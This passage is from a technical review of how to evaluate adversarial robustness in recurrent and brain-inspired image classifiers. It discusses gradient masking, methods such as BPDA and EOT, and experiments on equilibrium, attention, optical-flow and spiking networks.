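where $g$ is the true gradient and $q$ is the share of $\|g\|_1$ at values where the attacker has the right sign. With the right sign on three quarters of the gradient, the attack has half its full strength. With the right sign on half of it, the attack achieves nothing on average. A first-pass attack on a network with strong surround inhibition could fall anywhere in this range.

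Gradients that point the wrong way also occur in published defences. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examines SABRE, a defence that processes the image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. One version of its code contained a rounding function whose gradient was negative almost everywhere, so following it led away from the adversarial examples. On a later version, the standard attack raised accuracy to 100%. When Carlini negated the attack's step size, accuracy fell to 4%.

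### What an approximate gradient missed in a network with shared weights

The clearest measurements come from *deep equilibrium models*, which, like a recurrent network, apply the same layer repeatedly, with the image as a constant input, until the activity stops changing. At this fixed point, every Jacobian in the sum is the same matrix $J$, so the sum becomes a geometric series with the limit $(I-J)^{-1}$. Software can then compute the gradient, called the *implicit gradient*, without storing any of the steps. It is exact only if the activity has fully settled.

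Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, trained such a model on CIFAR-10 against PGD at 8/255 and allowed it only eight iterations. The activity was still far from settled at the end. The estimated robustness of this one model depended almost entirely on the attack:

| Attack on the same model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24% |
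| PGD with the implicit gradient, 10 steps | 79.97% |
| PGD with the implicit gradient, 1,000 steps | 80.10% |
| PGD with an unrolled gradient, 10 steps | 37.07% |
| PGD with an unrolled gradient, 1,000 steps | 36.39% |
| Square (no gradient) | 5.95% |

Using a hundred times more attack steps made almost no difference with either gradient, so checking only for convergence would not have revealed a problem. The unrolled gradient in these tests was itself an approximation, because it covered only a few additional updates after the solver had stopped and not the solver's own iterations. The 5.95% result under the Square attack suggests how much the attacks using this gradient missed.

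A robustness test also has to attack the state that the model uses for its answer. Yang and colleagues tested another model, which ran for 50 iterations and read out the class from an early state. It scored 86.98% on clean images and 75.25% under an attack on the final state, but only 12.44% under an attack on an intermediate state. The same concern applies to recurrent convolutional networks that report an answer at every time step. *Predify* (2021), a study of networks with predictive feedback, points out that the activity in such a network changes at each step and the boundaries between classes change with it.

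Under the strongest attacks that Yang and colleagues found, their best small model had 47.12% accuracy, compared with 48.51% for an ordinary ResNet-18 with about the same number of parameters and the same kind of adversarial training. For the larger pair, the accuracies were 51.70% and 52.19%. A deep equilibrium model without adversarial training had 0% accuracy under ten-step PGD, so sharing weights over many steps did not protect it.

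Researchers often justify approximate gradients by the memory that exact ones need. Ordinary backpropagation stores the activity of every step, so its memory use grows in proportion to $T$. *Gradient checkpointing* uses less memory. It saves only the state at each step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time, taking its derivative and discarding the intermediate results. This gives the exact gradient and requires roughly one additional forward computation. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) used it against diffusion purification, a defence that adds noise to an image and removes it over many steps before classifying the result. The original evaluation, which approximated the gradient, reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With the full gradient, averaged over 20 draws of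 the noise, accuracy was 42.75%. *ADBM* (2024), another paper on this defence, had already criticised earlier tests of it, including one that computed the full gradient but used too few attack steps or noise samples.

Purification takes far more steps than the four that Spoerer and colleagues used in their 2017 networks, so memory is a poor reason not to unroll a recurrent convolutional network. A defence is also no more robust than another just because it takes ten times as long to attack, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

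### Shrinking and exploding products

Even a complete and correct gradient can be hard to use. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradient: *shattered* gradients, which are missing or wrong because of non-differentiable operations or numerical errors; *stochastic* gradients, which depend on randomness at test time; and *vanishing or exploding* gradients. They attribute the last kind mainly to defences that run a network repeatedly on its own output, which makes the unrolled computation extremely deep. Recurrent networks fit this description well.

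If every Jacobian shrinks vectors by a factor of ten, the first image copy in an eight-step network contributes a gradient about $10^{-7}$ times its original size. This does not harm FGSM or PGD much, because they use only the sign of each entry, and $\mathrm{sign}(c\,g)=\mathrm{sign}(g)$ for any positive $c$. Attacks under an $\ell_2$ budget usually divide the gradient by its length, which also removes the scale. Shrinkage becomes a problem when gradient entries round to zero. 32-bit arithmetic can represent values down to about $10^{-45}$, but the 16-bit arithmetic that many programs use for speed stops near $6\times10^{-8}$. An attack on a recurrent network should therefore run in 32-bit precision, and the attacker should check how many gradient entries are exactly zero.

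Exploding products do more damage. If each step magnifies a disturbance by three, eight steps magnify it by 6,561. A change of one grey level in the input would then alter the final activity by about 26 units, and many units would switch on or off well before the change grew that large. The gradient is correct at the starting point but is accurate only within a region much smaller than one attack step. An attacker can average over many nearby points to estimate the slope of the loss at the scale of a step. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) did this to a network with k-winners-take-all units, the design that AutoAttack had scored at 18.50%. They estimated each gradient from 20,000 small perturbations and ran PGD for 100 steps, which reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%.

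When the iteration is meant to clean up the image before classification, Athalye and colleagues suggest a change of variables that restricts the attacker's search to images the loop would leave unchanged. The attacker then does not need to differentiate through the loop.

### Saturated outputs and the wrong loss

Recurrent networks that accumulate evidence can produce very large logits by the last step, and the cross-entropy gradient then rounds to zero. An attacker can avoid this by using a loss on the logits, either the difference of logits ratio or the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit.

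The loss also has to measure what the attacker wants. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. They found several evaluations in which even a perfect optimiser would have failed, because the loss was a poor proxy for misclassification. This mistake is easy to make with a recurrent network. An attacker who reuses Spoerer and colleagues' training loss, which covers all four time steps, can increase it by fooling the network at steps one to three while the answer at step four, which is the one scored, stays correct. The attack's loss should use only the output that determines the score.

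### Gates, spikes and stand-in derivatives

Some brain-inspired networks contain operations with no useful derivative, such as a unit that either fires or stays silent, a competition that silences all but a few units, or a rule that stops the recurrence once the answer seems certain. A small change to the input usually doesn't alter which units are active or when the recurrence stops, so the derivatives of these choices are zero almost everywhere and no gradient passes through them.

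An attacker can get around a gate with no useful gradient by using *Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation* (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. The attacker runs the forward pass unchanged, then replaces the gate on the backward pass with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the operation returns something close to its own input, as a denoiser does, the identity function is enough. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, and the attack usually needs more iterations, but the errors tend to average out. The forward pass has to keep the real operation. In Athalye and colleagues' tests, using the smooth function in both directions was much weaker, and it failed completely against some defences.

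Their test of *thermometer encoding* shows the effect. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones that record which thresholds the value exceeds. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the designers' own attack reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 50%, while BPDA reduced it to 0%. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move an image towards more probable ones. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy at the same budget and dismissed an end-to-end attack because of vanishing gradients and the computation required, but BPDA reduced accuracy to 9%.

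BPDA can also hide a gradient. SABRE's original code applied it to a step that was already differentiable, which replaced a useful gradient with a crude one. When Carlini removed BPDA from the code, SABRE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 dropped to 0%. Tramèr and colleagues therefore treat BPDA as a last resort.

Spiking networks, whose units communicate through all-or-nothing pulses over many time steps, need a stand-in derivative even for training. This is usually a *surrogate gradient*, a smooth bump centred on the firing threshold. An attack's success depends on which surrogate the attacker uses. According to *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025), the common practice of reusing the training surrogate can make an attack ineffective. The paper runs each attack with several surrogates and counts an image as broken if any succeeds. *Towards Effective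 and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the surrogate to each unit's membrane potential, since a fixed bump passes almost no gradient through a unit far from its threshold. Attacks on recurrent networks with hard gates need the same care, because a poor stand-in adds error at every time step.

### Noise and averaged gradients

When a network adds random noise to its activity, each run has a different gradient. *Expectation over transformation* (EOT) attacks the average behaviour of the network. If $z$ is the noise, the gradient of the expected loss is the expected gradient, so the attacker averages over $K$ runs:

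$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[L(x,y;z)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(x,y;z_k).$$

In a recurrent network, $z_k$ includes the noise at every time step of one complete run, and the backward pass must use the same noise as its forward pass.

A rough calculation shows why one run is not enough. If the gradient at some pixel has Gaussian variation between runs, with a standard deviation five times its mean, a single run gives the correct sign 58% of the time. The average of 25 runs is right 84% of the time, and the average of 100 runs is right 98% of the time. If all pixels are alike, the formula for the two-unit example gives the attack 16%, 68% and 95% of its full strength in these three cases. PGD does some of this averaging by itself because each step draws new noise, but single-step attacks do none.

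One example is *stochastic activation pruning*, which randomly silences units. The original tests used only a single step along the gradient of one random run. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten runs at each step and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

Noise also complicates scoring, because a noisy network sometimes misclassifies an image by chance, and an attacker who keeps trying until one run fails will count those accidents as successes. Du and colleagues therefore average the network's output over many runs before scoring. In their main comparison, averaging over 50 runs instead of using one raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% and lowered accuracy under attack from 45.69% to 42.75%. The single-run figures had understated both clean accuracy and the strength of the attack.

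### The five warning signs

Gomes took three warning signs of hidden gradients from a list of five by Athalye and colleagues: gradient-free attacks beat white-box ones, attacks with no limit on perturbation size fail on some images, and larger perturbation budgets don't raise the success rate. The other two signs are that one-step attacks beat iterative ones and that random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.

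The two-unit network under a first-pass attack shows three of the checklist's signs of masking. The unlimited attack fails, a larger budget makes the attack less effective, and SPSA would outperform the gradient attack because it measures the deployed output's true slope of −0.8. The signs can be much fainter in a network with thousands of inputs and a gradient that is wrong in only some of them. Gomes calls the checklist crude for a related reason, which is that its tests mostly give yes-or-no answers although masking comes in degrees. Gomes instead proposes measurements such as how closely the direction of the gradient at the image matches the direction in which PGD finally finds a high loss.

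Passing all five tests does not show that a network's gradients are sound. Athalye and colleagues said that the list may not cover every case, but many people came to treat it as sufficient. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. *Parametric noise injection* adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or activity and learns the noise's strength during adversarial training. It passed all five tests in its designers' evaluation. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise and attacked them with ten-step PGD, first on its own and then with EOT. The noisy networks in this table have noise on their weights, with one learned strength per layer.

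| Network and budget | Without noise, PGD | With noise, PGD | With noise, PGD and EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S transformer, 1,000 classes, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S transformer, 1,000 classes, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to improve robustness by 2.5 to almost 10 points. With EOT, the noisy network is less robust than the plain one in every comparison, and the same holds for all the other variants Popovic and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that the noise also weakened the attack used in adversarial training, so the network learned from easier examples. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but note that even then the checklist may miss some cases.

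### A differentiable network that defeated AutoAttack

In the cases so far, hidden gradients have an identifiable cause, such as a gate, noise or a missing term. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe a case with no obvious cause. They placed a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier. This front end was fully convolutional and differentiable, and had a skip connection, a direct path that carries the input past the layers and normally helps gradients flow. They trained only the front end, on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch and with a very small learning rate. The front end barely changed the images, and clean accuracy stayed about the same.

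This combination, placed in front of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, kept 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD with five restarts. The Square attack reduced its accuracy to 1%, and BPDA reduced it to 0%. In another experiment, Boytsov and colleagues used a classifier that had gone through mild adversarial training, with a budget of 2/255, and attacked at 8/255 on 500 test images. They also combined three such networks into a *randomised ensemble*, which picks one at random for each query.

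| Attack | One network with front end | Randomised ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same, followed by Square | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Perturbations computed without the front end | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The ensemble's apparent robust accuracy of 90.8% would have beaten every network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. A simple adaptive attack showed that its real robust accuracy is at most 18.2%, with a sampling uncertainty of ±3.6 points. Because the front end hardly changes the image, Boytsov and colleagues computed the perturbations on the classifier behind it and transferred them to the ensemble.

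Square fails against the ensemble because it keeps a change only if the loss rises, and when the network switches between two queries, the loss can rise for reasons unrelated to the change. Randomness alone does not defeat AutoAttack. Ensembles of three differently built networks without front ends had accuracies of 29% to 47% under AutoAttack, slightly below the average of their members under PGD. AutoAttack failed against the first ensemble because masked gradients stopped its gradient attacks and randomness stopped Square, its gradient-free attack.

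The networks did show one of the warning signs, as their accuracy fell slowly when the attack budget grew and was still above zero when the attacker could change every pixel to any value. A recurrent network with noise on its units has both ingredients of this failure, and its state update often contains a skip connection. For example, the averaging rule in Montobbio and colleagues' KerCNN passes half of the previous activity straight through. A differentiable design and a direct path for the gradient therefore do not guarantee that an attacker can use the gradient.

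### How to attack a recurrent network

1. Fix the output to attack. Record the time step or steps that produce the answer, any averaging or stopping rule, and any noise. The attack should maximise a loss on the logits of exactly this output.

2. Differentiate through every step, without stopped gradients, in full precision, and with checkpointing if memory runs short. Then nudge the image slightly in a few random directions and compare the measured change in the loss with the change that the gradient predicts. In the two-unit network, this check returns −0.8 where a first-pass gradient gives +1.

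3. Repair only what is broken. BPDA belongs at operations without a useful derivative, and EOT belongs in networks with noise. Increase the number of noise samples until accuracy stops falling. Tramèr and colleagues advise keeping the attack as close to plain gradient descent as possible, because every addition is another place for mistakes.

4. Run PGD until more effort changes nothing, varying the step size and the random starting points as well as the number of steps. One ensemble defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined kept 48% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01 under its designers' ten-step attacks. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, 250 steps to 10%, three repetitions to 7%, and a different attack on the remaining images to 0%.

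5. Add attacks that do not depend on the unrolled gradient. These include Square or SPSA on the deployed output, and perturbations transferred from the first feedforward pass, from the same network with a different number of steps, and from a feedforward network of similar size. If any of them breaks images that the end-to-end attack missed, the end-to-end gradient needs another look.

6. Increase the budget until accuracy reaches zero. If it does not, the attack is at fault, and its results at smaller budgets are unreliable too.

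7. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack, as AutoAttack does. Reporting each attack's accuracy separately and quoting the lowest figure overstates robustness, because different attacks break different images. For noisy networks, score the average output over many runs.

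## Experiments that vary the number of recurrent steps

A recurrent network can run for two steps or twenty with the same weights, so researchers can vary the number of steps and attack each version. Few groups have done this with a white-box attack, and in most of their experiments something else also changed, such as the amount of computation, the clean accuracy, or how much of the gradient the attacker had access to.

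### What extra steps can do to a perturbation

A linear network is enough to show that more steps can help or hurt. Suppose its activity follows $h_t = Jh_{t-1} + Bx$ with the image held on, and suppose $J$ is symmetric, so that the activity splits into independent directions. In a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the input accumulates over $T$ steps with a gain of

$$g_T(\lambda) = 1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^{T-1} = \frac{1-\lambda^{T}}{1-\lambda}.$$

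If every direction had the same gain, recurrence would scale the evidence for the class and the perturbation alike, and no decision would change. Robustness changes only when the two have different eigenvalues. In this example, the direction that carries the class has $\lambda=0.5$ and the direction the attacker uses has $\lambda=-0.5$:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
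| Gain for the class | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2 |
| Gain for the attacker | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Ratio | 1 | 3 | 2.3 | 3 | 3 |

The ratio triples after two recurrent steps, falls somewhat at the third, and barely changes after that. If the eigenvalues were swapped, recurrence would help the attacker by the same factor. Ordinary training could well produce this harmful arrangement, because it reinforces any direction that separates the classes, including subtle ones that an attacker can easily perturb.

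In *The effect of recurrence on adversarial robustness*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sharma (2022) added recurrence to a scaled-down ResNet in the style of CORnet, a family of networks whose recurrent hierarchy is closer to the brain's than that of classical recurrent models. The recurrent version resisted adversarial attacks better than the baseline in some settings and worse in others. Recurrence also made the network's feature maps change less under perturbation.

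Sharma's explanation, that biological recurrence averages out white noise over space and time, is a weak reason to expect protection from an attacker. An adversarial perturbation on a still image is identical at every step, so averaging over time removes none of it. Averaging over space can weaken fine-grained perturbations, as the smoothing in KerCNNs probably does, but an attacker who differentiates through the averaging can choose a coarser pattern.

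### Running until the activity settles

Deep equilibrium models are the limiting case, in which the recurrence reaches a fixed point. Experiments contradicted the expectation that these models would be robust. As *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) recounts, researchers had expected small disturbances to die away because the fixed point acts as a local attractor.

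The linear network explains why the expectation was wrong. The network returns to its attractor after a one-off disturbance to its activity, but an adversarial perturbation stays on the input and moves the attractor by $(I-J)^{-1}B\delta$. In a direction with $\lambda=0.9$, a one-off disturbance shrinks to 35% of its size within ten steps, while the network amplifies a lasting change to its input tenfold.

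Yang and colleagues compared equilibrium models with ResNets, matching both the number of parameters and the adversarial training, which few comparisons do. The equilibrium models performed slightly worse.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), from the same group, present more encouraging results in a second paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of DEQs with Explicit Regulations Along the Neural Dynamics*. They found that adversarial training constrains the final state but not the intermediate ones, whose class predictions tend to be uncertain. They adjusted the input progressively during the iteration to make those predictions more certain, and computed the training loss on randomly chosen intermediate states. They report that the resulting models outperform strong feedforward baselines. If the input adjustment also runs at test time, an attacker has to differentiate through both it and the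 solver, and approximating either step could inflate the measured robustness.

### More attention steps against longer attacks

The most thorough experiment on step count is in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020), which puts a recurrent controller on top of a ResNet-152. The ResNet processes the image once and produces a 28×28 grid of features. At each step, the controller forms four queries from its state, compares them with every grid position, and receives a sum of the features weighted by how well each position matches. It then updates its state, and after the last step it outputs the class. The recurrence is top-down but acts only on the ResNet's output, so the convolutional layers remain feedforward.

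Zoran and colleagues trained separate networks with 2, 4, 8 and 16 attention steps on ImageNet, all with adversarial perturbations of up to 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet. The attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker had to make the network predict one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any wrong prediction. The whole network is differentiable and the loss uses the last step's output, so the attacker's gradient should pass through every attention step. Training used a ten-step attack for the first five networks in the table and a thirty-step attack for the last three. DENOISE, a feedforward network with built-in feature denoising, held the previous record.

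| Network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 70.66% | 53.48% | 36.91% | 29.5% |
| 2 attention steps | 72.30% | 55.08% | 40.13% | 33.97% |
| 4 attention steps | 72.48% | 56.78% | 42.54% | 37.99% |
| 8 attention steps | 72.14% | 56.02% | 42.63% | 38.48% |
| 16 attention steps | 72.54% | 57.45% | 44.19% | 38.70% |
| ResNet-152, stronger training | 63.62% | 53.30% | 39.56% | 36.18% |
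| DENOISE, stronger training | 66.02% | 56.33% | 45.84% | 43.39% |
| 16 attention steps, stronger training | 64.55% | 55.08% | 47.18% | 46.11% |

Zoran and colleagues describe a "computational race" in which extra attention steps offset a longer attack. Their results support this up to four steps. Against 1,000 PGD steps, going from two attention steps to four adds 4.0 points, while going from four to sixteen adds 0.7. The attack made the network assign its target class to 47.5% of images with four attention steps and 48.2% with sixteen, so the longer network was slightly worse on this measure. More attention steps may give the attacker more to exploit. In one example, the perturbation made some background branches look a little like a dog, and several queries drifted from the bird towards the branches.

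Tripling the length of the training attack raised the sixteen-step network's accuracy under attack by 7.4 points, ten times the gain from increasing the number of attention steps from four to sixteen. It also lowered clean accuracy by eight points. With equally strong training, the recurrent network beats ResNet-152 by 9.9 points and DENOISE by 2.7.

Part of the 9.9 points may come from the ResNet inside the attention networks. Zoran and colleagues changed its strides to keep the 28×28 grid, where a standard ResNet ends at 7×7. If the baseline kept the standard strides, its last two stages processed a quarter and a sixteenth as many positions. This doesn't affect comparisons among the attention networks, which all share the modified ResNet.

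Under an untargeted attack of 200 steps at 16/255, the recurrent network's accuracy was only 9.8%, compared with 6.3% for ResNet-152. At 4/255, the recurrent network's accuracy was 46.75%, about the same as that of a feedforward network trained for a smoother loss (47.0%).

The SPSA attack used to check for masked gradients was too weak to expose hidden adversarial examples. At 16/255 it left 59.6% accuracy, more than even the ten-step PGD attack did. Zoran and colleagues acknowledge that the SPSA results are of little use for comparing the networks, and they concede in a footnote that PGD may not suit sequential models. They also show that the loss is smooth around an example image and that the accuracy of the strongest network barely changes between 100 and 1,000 PGD steps. Both results are consistent with an effective attack, but neither rules out masking.

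### An optical-flow network with 1, 6 and 12 iterations

Garcia-Duran and colleagues compared their fly model with RAFT, a network that estimates *optical flow*, which is the motion of each point between two video frames. RAFT starts by assuming no motion and repeatedly corrects this estimate with the same recurrent unit, so running more iterations adds no parameters. They ran one pretrained RAFT for 1, 6 and 12 iterations and trained a small classifier on its final hidden state to predict whether an approaching object would hit the observer.

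The attack changed the texture on the object's surface, using 100 steps of PGD with two random restarts and a step size that halved whenever progress stalled. The budgets apply to the texture before a squashing function turns it into brightness, so they can't be compared with 8/255. The score in the table is roughly the average accuracy over all budgets, calculated as the area under the curve of accuracy against budget divided by the range of budgets. The hexRAFT networks have the same design, but Garcia-Duran and colleagues trained them on the coarse hexagonal input that the fly model receives.

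| Network and attack | 1 iteration | 6 iterations | 12 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, $\ell_2$ | 0.625 | 0.657 | 0.766 |
| RAFT, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.674 | 0.703 | 0.793 |
| hexRAFT, $\ell_2$ | 0.531 | 0.516 | 0.524 |
| hexRAFT, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.631 | 0.651 | 0.632 |

Garcia-Duran and colleagues conclude that recurrence improves RAFT's robustness to white-box attacks. Most of the gain appears between 6 and 12 iterations, and hexRAFT shows no gain. They also report that extra iterations did not help against transfer attacks or NES, a gradient-free method, and made RAFT more vulnerable to fog and camera shake.

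A detail of RAFT's design could produce this pattern without any real gain. Write $h_t$ for RAFT's hidden state and $f_t$ for its flow estimate, with $f_0=0$. Each iteration computes

$$h_t = U(h_{t-1}, f_{t-1}, x), \qquad f_t = f_{t-1} + D(h_t),$$

so the image affects the new hidden state by three routes:

$$\frac{dh_t}{dx} = \frac{\partial U}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial U}{\partial h}\frac{dh_{t-1}}{dx} + \frac{\partial U}{\partial f}\frac{df_{t-1}}{dx}.$$

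As commonly implemented, RAFT treats the flow estimate as a constant at the start of every iteration, which deletes the last term. Garcia-Duran and colleagues do not say whether they restored it for the attack. With one iteration the deletion has no effect, because $f_0$ does not depend on the image. The term is missing from five updates with six iterations and from eleven with twelve. If the stopped gradient stayed in place, the attacker's gradient became less complete as the number of iterations grew, which could weaken the attack and make the network look more robust.

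Two of their results suggest that the attack on the 12-iteration network was too weak. Under the $\ell_\infty$ budgets, textures optimised against other networks lowered its score to 0.741, whereas textures optimised against the network itself lowered it only to 0.793. A white-box attacker can also use the transferred textures, so 0.741 is the better estimate of its robustness. For the 6-iteration network, the direct attack was stronger, as expected, with a score of 0.703 compared with 0.744 under transfer. Using the lower score for each network reduces the gain from 6 to 12 iterations from 0.090 to 0.038.

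The other result comes from a Carlini-Wagner attack, which balances keeping the perturbation small against causing misclassification. No run fooled the 12-iteration RAFT on as many as 80% of frames, even with a weight on misclassification as high as 100,000. An attacker with that much freedom could match the object's brightness to the background's, which should leave little to detect unless the rendering adds shading. The failure of an almost unlimited attack is one of the standard signs of gradient masking.

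The NES result is weaker evidence because the attack estimated each gradient from 15 samples, for a texture with 16,384 values, and would probably have performed poorly against any network.

hexRAFT is evidence against this explanation. It presumably has the same stopped gradient, yet its score doesn't rise with the number of iterations. The missing term may matter less there, since a coarse input gives the flow estimate less to refine. Attacking the 12-iteration RAFT again with the gradient restored would settle the question.

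### The fly's wiring against learned wiring

The fly model, FlyNet, is also recurrent, but it updates once per video frame instead of refining its answer on a fixed input, so a result for RAFT would not apply to it. Garcia-Duran and colleagues compared it with two networks that use the same equations. FlyNet takes its 1.51 million connections from the fly's measured wiring and has only 734 free parameters. The first control, CTRNN, learns its connection strengths and signs over a wider neighbourhood and has 7.51 million connections. The second, sCTRNN, is CTRNN pruned to FlyNet's number of connections and trained further.

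| Network | PGD, $\ell_2$ | PGD, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|
| FlyNet | 0.379 | 0.569 |
| CTRNN | 0.537 | 0.658 |
| sCTRNN | 0.616 | 0.675 |
| Feedforward network, two frames | 0.385 | 0.592 |

FlyNet was the least robust of the three under every adversarial attack, and no better than a small feedforward network. Its wiring seems to improve efficiency instead, because it needs about a quarter of CTRNN's computation and does nearly as well on fog, flicker and noise. The comparison can't isolate the effect of wiring, since sCTRNN has over 1.5 million free parameters. Garcia-Duran and colleagues also trained only one network of each kind, so the differences may partly be due to chance in training.

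Gradient masking is not a concern for FlyNet's low score, because an attack that used no gradient through the network also succeeded. FlyNet detects motion by correlating neighbouring points in the image across a short delay, as real flies do. Garcia-Duran and colleagues, with no access to FlyNet, optimised a texture to reverse this correlation in the input, and the predicted probability of a collision fell to about 0.3. A texture optimised to strengthen the correlation kept the probability above 0.8.

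### A spiking network with internal loops

Chen, Huang and Han (2026), in *A Highly Robust Spiking Recurrent Neural Network Model Inspired by Biological Vision*, report the largest gains of any study here, 21 to 32 points. Their network begins with fixed filters modelled on V1 neurons, without V1's random noise. Three blocks then represent the higher visual areas V2, V4 and IT, and each feeds its output back into itself. All units are spiking, and the control is a spiking version of VGG16, an ordinary feedforward network.

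The main reported gains were against FGSM at 8/255, using a gradient computed from firing rates, on networks without adversarial training. Accuracy was higher than the control's by 31.6 points on SVHN (photographed house numbers), 22.1 on CIFAR-10 and 21.0 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. With adversarial training at 2/255, the gains fell to 20.6, 8.8 and 6.9 points.

| CIFAR-10, FGSM at 8/255 | Spiking VGG16 | Recurrent spiking network |
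|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 18.12% | 40.23% |
| Adversarial training | 46.82% | 55.61% |

FGSM is a poor basis for these claims, since Gomes's undefended ResNet-18 scored slightly higher under FGSM at the same budget, even though PGD broke it completely. Chen and colleagues also ran PGD and found a gain of 43 points on SVHN, but they used only four steps of 2/255. These steps add up to exactly the budget, so an attack that starts at the original image can reach the edge of the permitted region only if it never changes direction.

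Chen and colleagues ran each attack with two kinds of gradient, one through the time steps and one through the firing rates. Using both is better than using one, but they do not describe trying different surrogates for the firing threshold, as *Attacking the Spike* (2022) did for other spiking networks. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) attacked SNN-RAT, an adversarially trained spiking network, with FGSM. The surrogate used in SNN-RAT's training left 45.01% accuracy, and other surrogates gave stronger attacks. Chen and colleagues beat SNN-RAT by 5.86 points under FGSM with gradients through time, but a better surrogate could reverse that ranking.

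*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* uses a stronger test, combining its several surrogates with ten-step PGD and Auto-PGD and adding the Square attack and, on one dataset, an attack through firing rates. Until someone runs a similar test on the recurrent spiking network, its 40% on CIFAR-10 is a loose upper bound on its robustness, and the true figure could be close to zero.

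Chen and colleagues say that repeated spiking layers pass on fewer of the input's features, which filters out adversarial noise but lowers clean accuracy. If fewer spikes get through the layers, the surrogate gradient probably passes through them poorly too, which is another reason to doubt the design's robustness.

Recurrence played a modest role in these tests. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose and then fell as the number of loops increased, peaking at three passes through each block. Removing the V1 front end and the loops in turn showed that accuracy under FGSM improved markedly only when the network had both.

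### What else changed besides recurrence

The studies differ in how well they isolate the effect of recurrence:

| Comparison | Free parameters | Clean accuracy | Adversarial training | Gradient through every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoran and colleagues, 2 to 16 attention steps | Same | 72.1% to 72.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Garcia-Duran and colleagues, RAFT with 1 to 12 iterations | Same | Above 90% in all | No | Not stated |
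| Garcia-Duran and colleagues, FlyNet and its controls | 734 to 1.51 million | Above 90% in all | No | Not stated |
| Chen and colleagues, recurrent spiking network and VGG16 | Not stated | 1.9 to 15.8 points lower | With and without | Through surrogates |

The spiking network's main problem is its accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, it loses 15.8 points on these images but gains 21.0 points under a one-step attack.

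Depth is harder to control for. Running a network for longer makes the unrolled computation deeper, and a feedforward network of the same depth might gain as much robustness. Chen and colleagues chose VGG16 as their control because the longest path through their network has 16 layers. But three passes through three blocks of three convolutions make 27 convolutions, so the unrolled network is probably deeper than VGG16. Zoran and colleagues' ResNet-152 has a fixed depth, and the attention steps add computation on top of it.

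Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time*, matched depth by comparing a ResNet with 24 convolutional blocks to recurrent networks that repeat one block. With 24 iterations and one-sixth of the parameters, a recurrent network beat the ResNet on CIFAR images with common corruptions such as noise and blur. More severely corrupted images needed more iterations, with the network reaching 60% accuracy after 6 iterations at medium severity and after 13 at the highest. These results show an advantage of recurrence at equal depth for common corruptions. Repeating the comparison under an end-to-end attack would test whether the advantage extends to adversarial robustness.

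The experiment would also have to attack the rule that sets the number of steps. Tran and colleagues train their network on a side task of predicting how far an image has been rotated, and at test time they run it for the number of steps that gives the best accuracy on that task. An attacker who perturbs the test images could make the rotations harder to predict at the steps where the network would have classified the images correctly.

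## Lateral inhibition: the geometric argument and the white-box test

Unlike most recurrent mechanisms, lateral inhibition has a mathematical argument for why it should make a network harder to attack. The argument concerns the *locally competitive algorithm* (LCA), a recurrent network in which units with similar features suppress each other until only a few stay active. The argument describes single units well, but when researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory put an LCA layer at the front of a convolutional network and attacked the whole network with full knowledge of it, the layer gave little protection.

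### The locally competitive algorithm

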